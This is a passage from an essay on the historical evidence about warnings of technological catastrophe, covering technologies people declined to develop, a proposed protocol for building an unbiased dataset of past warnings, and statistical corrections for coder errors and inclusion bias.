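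Grace (2020) writes in *Discontinuous progress in history* that she once took the difficulty of finding good examples of discontinuities as a sign that few existed. She changed her mind because later suggestions were better and the team found many jumps where it wasn't looking for them. Her experience is a reason for caution about treating the European Environment Agency's failed search for needless precautions as evidence that few exist.

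Famous inventions were a poor guide to where the jumps were. Penicillin, for example, caused no jump in the trend of American syphilis deaths. Some results also depended on how the researchers measured progress. The Great Eastern's size was about 400 years ahead of the trend if ships had been growing at a steady or exponential rate, but only 11 to 13 years ahead on an accelerating curve, which fits the earlier warships better. The first telegraph cable carried a 140-character message far faster than a ship could, but it was slower than a ship for messages longer than about 1,400 words.

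Grace expects the broad picture to remain the same after further checking, although she would not be surprised if one or two of the ten events changed. The ten events are not independent, since four of them come from three closely related trends in the speed of crossing the Atlantic.

### Technologies that people chose not to develop

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* tests whether people will give up a valuable technology because it might harm others. Each case must involve someone who could have expected to gain substantially from a technology but held back because of harms that would not directly affect them. The researchers look for cases by brainstorming, asking other people and reading, then choose promising ones to investigate.

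By October 2023, AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* listed three investigated cases and eleven plausible ones that nobody on the project had studied. The three were:

- geoengineering, meaning deliberate intervention in the climate to limit global warming, which the researchers thought could be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century
- nuclear power, where they put the loss from restraint at $1 billion to $10 billion a year in some countries
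- vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers, which they thought could have saved at least 100,000 lives during the COVID-19 pandemic.

Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, admits that it is unclear who could have captured these gains. Nuclear power, for instance, would have produced much of its benefit as better public health, which no electricity company can sell. He calls this uncertainty the biggest reason to doubt that the cases show strong resistance to temptation. The problem is serious because a case with no tempted actor doesn't meet the project's own rule. Nuclear power also fits the rule badly because a government that closes its reactors is usually worried about its own citizens.

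All three are cases in which people did hold back, so they can't show how often people do so or what makes restraint succeed.

Comparisons within a case help a little. After the influential climate scientist Paul Crutzen broke a taboo by publishing on geoengineering in 2006, the number of papers on the subject rose more than twentyfold in two years. This suggests that disapproval, rather than a lack of ideas, had been holding the research back.

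In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), the AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas surveys a much wider range of cases, covering technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built. Some delays had nothing to do with danger. Weavers went without the flying shuttle for five thousand years, until 1733, apparently because nobody had thought of it. Other cases are more relevant to existential risk, such as a bomb that Edward Teller planned but nobody built, which would have been 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima.

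Maas has also published a longer list of about 160 candidate cases, in which he rates how strong the restraint was and how well each case would transfer to advanced AI. He calls these ratings subjective and says many of the cases need much more investigation.

He thinks such surveys probably underestimate restraint. People remember the weapons that governments built, while abandoned plans end up in footnotes or secret files. Historians may also assume that a government dropped a project because it would never have worked, when the real reason was fear of the consequences.

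It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and count every unbuilt or unpopular technology as restraint, which would make restraint look far too common. Maas attributes the decline of electric cars in the early twentieth century partly to a feeling that petrol cars were more masculine. But petrol cars could also travel further without stopping, and batteries remained a serious limitation for most of the century.

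His best evidence about frequency concerns nuclear weapons, because his list of nuclear programmes includes successes as well as abandoned projects. States undertook or considered some 31 to 38 weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. This is good evidence that a government's interest in a powerful weapon doesn't guarantee that it will build one. It is weaker evidence that fear of catastrophe motivates governments to stop, since some gave up their programmes because of cost, foreign pressure or an ally's promise of protection.

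### The missing dataset of warnings

In *marcel2's quick takes*, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum proposed a dataset that would test the argument from false alarms directly. It would list past claims that a new technology would lead to catastrophe for society, and record features of each claim, such as whether several people working on the technology thought it dangerous. marcel2 later suggested spending up to $20,000 on the work, and wanted the dataset to record how well each claim would have stood up to scrutiny at the time.

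As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published such a dataset. The closest substitutes still select cases by their outcome. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) lets visitors filter forecasts by "falsified" or "open", but has no category for forecasts that came true. Many of its entries, such as the 1958 prediction that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, aren't warnings.

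Dossier's *The AI Moral Panic Will Pass, Just Like All The Other Ones* relies on Techlashed, an online timeline built by Andrew Maynard of Arizona State University. Like Pessimists Archive, Techlashed collects only moral panics. Dossier picks nine of them, about technologies from writing to social media, and finds the pattern "comically consistent".

In *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, the political scientist John Mueller (2026) uses examples closer in scale to existential risk. He quotes a British prime minister's warning after the First World War that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, and Hans Morgenthau's 1979 claim that the world was heading inescapably for nuclear war. These are better comparisons than bicycles, but Mueller hand-picked them. They are also hard to score, because the next European war killed tens of millions of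 people without ending civilisation, and Morgenthau gave no date in the passage Mueller quotes.

### A protocol for building it

The compilers of a better dataset would have to settle the rules before they knew the results. They could proceed as follows:

1. Fix the sources and dates. The compilers might read one newspaper, one science magazine and one parliament's debates for randomly chosen weeks between 1900 and 1990.
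2. Write an eligibility rule. A claim might qualify if a named person or organisation says that a technology will or may kill at least a million people. Repetitions of the same warning count once. Statements that dismiss such a danger go on a separate list.
3. Copy each claim word for word before anyone looks up the outcome, and record the date, the predicted harm, any deadline and any stated probability.
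4. Give the claims to two coders, who label the outcomes separately using the same written instructions.
5. Let the coders answer "unresolved", and have them record whether anyone took precautions.
6. Publish every claim, along with the results under several coding rules. One version might leave out unresolved claims and another count them as false. One might accept any serious harm and another require the full predicted death toll.

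Large digital archives have made this more practical. *HistoRAG* (2026) describes a search system for 102,189 articles that the German magazine Der Spiegel published between 1950 and 1979, more than one person could read closely. Computing vocabulary changed a great deal over those years, and readers' letters probably used more everyday words than the articles did, so a fixed keyword search can miss relevant passages.

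A language model can find warnings phrased in words the researchers did not expect. But if the model was trained on later writing about which fears came true, that could affect which warnings it finds. People could read all the source material from a few randomly chosen weeks to see how much the search missed.

Drawing cases from a fixed source stops researchers from picking them by outcome, but no archive contains every warning. *Newswire* (2024), a database covering a century of American news, includes only stories that had regional or national importance at the time. It still reflects the choices editors made, and a warning that stayed inside a company or laboratory would not appear in it.

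About 400 independent claims would be enough to estimate the share that came true to within five percentage points, if chance were the only source of error. If two coders each spent two hours on every claim, the coding would take 1,600 hours in total, or most of one person's working year. marcel2's budget would probably be too small, though not by a huge margin.

This design would prevent several errors that make existing lists unreliable. Researchers could not leave out warnings that weaken their argument, or reword a claim once they knew what happened. But they would still know how famous cases turned out, and the design would not show whether precautions had prevented a harm.

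### Correcting for wrong labels

Coders will also mislabel some warnings, but analysts can allow for these errors if they know roughly how common they are. Greiner (2023), in *Regulatorisch falsch positive Entscheidungen*, treats risk assessments like medical tests, and the same approach works for labelling warnings. Sensitivity is the share of true warnings that the coder labels true, and specificity is the share of false warnings that the coder labels false.

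The warnings labelled true are a mixture of true ones that the coder got right and false ones that the coder got wrong:

observed share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Solving for the true share gives

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The formula requires the two terms in the denominator to add up to more than 1, which means the coder must do better than guessing.

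Coding mistakes matter most when true warnings are rare. Suppose only 2 per cent of warnings are true, and the coder correctly labels 95 per cent of the true warnings and 95 per cent of the false ones. The coder will label 6.8 per cent of all warnings true, more than three times the real share, and most of the warnings labelled true will be false. The formula recovers the 2 per cent, but only if the analyst knows the specificity precisely. An analyst who thought it was 93 per cent would get a share slightly below zero.

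Using two coders helps to estimate the error rate. If each independently makes mistakes in 10 per cent of cases, they should disagree in about 18 per cent of cases (2 × 0.1 × 0.9). An analyst who finds that level of disagreement can infer the 10 per cent error rate. But coders who rely on the same mistaken scientific review will make the same mistakes, so their disagreements reveal only some of the errors.

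Errors that mostly go in one direction distort the estimate more. Mazur labelled 58 per cent of his 31 health warnings valid. If he recognised every valid warning but also accepted 30 per cent of the invalid ones, the kind of mistake that worried Cox, the true share of valid warnings on his list would be 40 per cent. If he recognised every invalid warning but missed 30 per cent of the valid ones, the true share would be 83 per cent.

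### Mazur's 31 warnings with the errors combined

The following calculation combines three sources of error in Mazur's figure of 58 per cent. It assumes that true warnings were between half and twice as likely as false ones to get into Lawless's catalogue, and that Mazur labelled 90 per cent of each kind correctly.

| Errors allowed for | Share of all warnings that were valid |
|---|---|
| Chance alone | 41% to 74% |
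| Chance and a twofold inclusion bias | 26% to 85% |
| Chance, inclusion bias and 10% mislabelling | 24% to 89% |

The order of the corrections matters. Mazur labelled warnings that were already in the catalogue, so the analyst has to correct the labels first and the inclusion bias afterwards. At the lower end, the label correction changes 40.8 per cent to

(0.408 + 0.9 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.385

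which is odds of about 0.62. Halving the odds to allow for the inclusion bias gives 0.31, or 24 per cent. At the upper end, the same steps change 73.6 per cent to 79.5 per cent and then to 89 per cent.

Mislabelling adds little here because the assumed errors are equally common in both directions and the observed share is near half, so the errors largely cancel out. The last two ranges rest on assumed values, because nobody has measured the inclusion bias or Mazur's error rate, so they are not 95 per cent intervals like the one in the top row. Readers can put other assumptions into the same formulas.

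Even this wide range counts against the view that health warnings about technology are nearly always wrong. If only 5 per cent of such warnings were valid, then either true ones were at least 12 times as likely as false ones to get into the catalogue, or Mazur made far more mistakes than the calculation allows.

But none of the 31 warnings in Mazur's sample was a warning of human extinction. Anyone who applies his range to extinction warnings is assuming that they are about as reliable as warnings about food additives and medicines, and a larger or cleaner sample of health warnings could not test that assumption.

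### Where historical evidence ranks

Historical data can be used to estimate existential risks without counting warnings at all, for example by working out how often asteroids strike. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, reviewed 67 published estimates covering 13 kinds of hazard. They rated ten methods on rigour, treatment of uncertainty, accessibility to small research groups, and usefulness for policy and communication. These are some of the ratings:

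| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophical arguments, such as the doomsday argument | Very low | Very low | High | Very low |
| Extrapolation from historical data and simple models | Low | Low | High | Low |
| One person's opinion | Low to medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Structured discussion among experts | Medium to high | Medium | Low | Medium |
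| Adapting large scientific models | High | High | Very low | High |

Historical extrapolation ranks above pure philosophical argument but well below the best methods, partly because researchers can reach very different answers from similar evidence. For example, two teams used the same simple model to estimate the risk of a pandemic from laboratory research on influenza, and their results differed by a factor of more than ten million.

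Beard and colleagues still consider historical estimates useful starting points that later evidence can revise. They also recommend counting near misses. Suppose there is a 0.4 per cent chance each year that an asteroid of a certain size will hit the Earth. There is then a 67 per cent chance that none will hit in a century, so a hundred-year record of impacts would probably suggest no risk. Counting the asteroids that passed close by would give a much better estimate.

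The ratings are informal judgements, and the historical methods they cover are mostly attempts to calculate how often a disaster happens. Detailed case studies may be more useful for finding out how a disaster could happen. But every source of AI risk estimates that Beard and colleagues reviewed relied at least partly on subjective judgement.

Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute replied the same year in *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*, noting that the methods with the best results were also the hardest to use. In *Existential Risk Assessment* (2020), Beard, Rowe and Fox accepted this trade-off but argued that researchers could easily improve on both counts. In their original review, they had complained that many people publish estimates without explaining their reasoning or saying how uncertain they are, although doing so takes little extra work.

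Baum also questions whether analysts always need to quantify a risk. An action that would reduce a risk and has no drawbacks is worth taking whatever the size of the risk. Decision-makers may also learn more from an analysis of how a disaster could unfold than from the resulting probability. This is a good argument for careful case studies, but most precautions against a powerful technology have drawbacks, so the size of the risk usually matters.

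His most useful point for historians is that the probability of an existential catastrophe has two parts. As *Quantifying the probability of existential catastrophe* sets it out,

P(existential catastrophe) = P1 × P2

where P1 is the probability of an initial event, such as a nuclear war, and P2 is the probability that the event would be severe enough to count as an existential catastrophe. Historical crises and near misses are evidence about P1. They reveal much less about P2, which depends on how the survivors would cope. People don't even know how severe an event would have to be, for example whether civilisation could recover if 99 per cent of the population died.

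Suppose that reasonable estimates of P1 differ by a factor of 10 and those of P2 by a factor of 100, so that estimates of the overall risk differ by a factor of up to 1,000. Excellent historical research might reduce the disagreement about P1 to a factor of 2. It would not do the same for P2, because no past catastrophe has tested whether humanity could recover from a worldwide collapse of civilisation, so estimates of the overall risk could still differ by a factor of 200.
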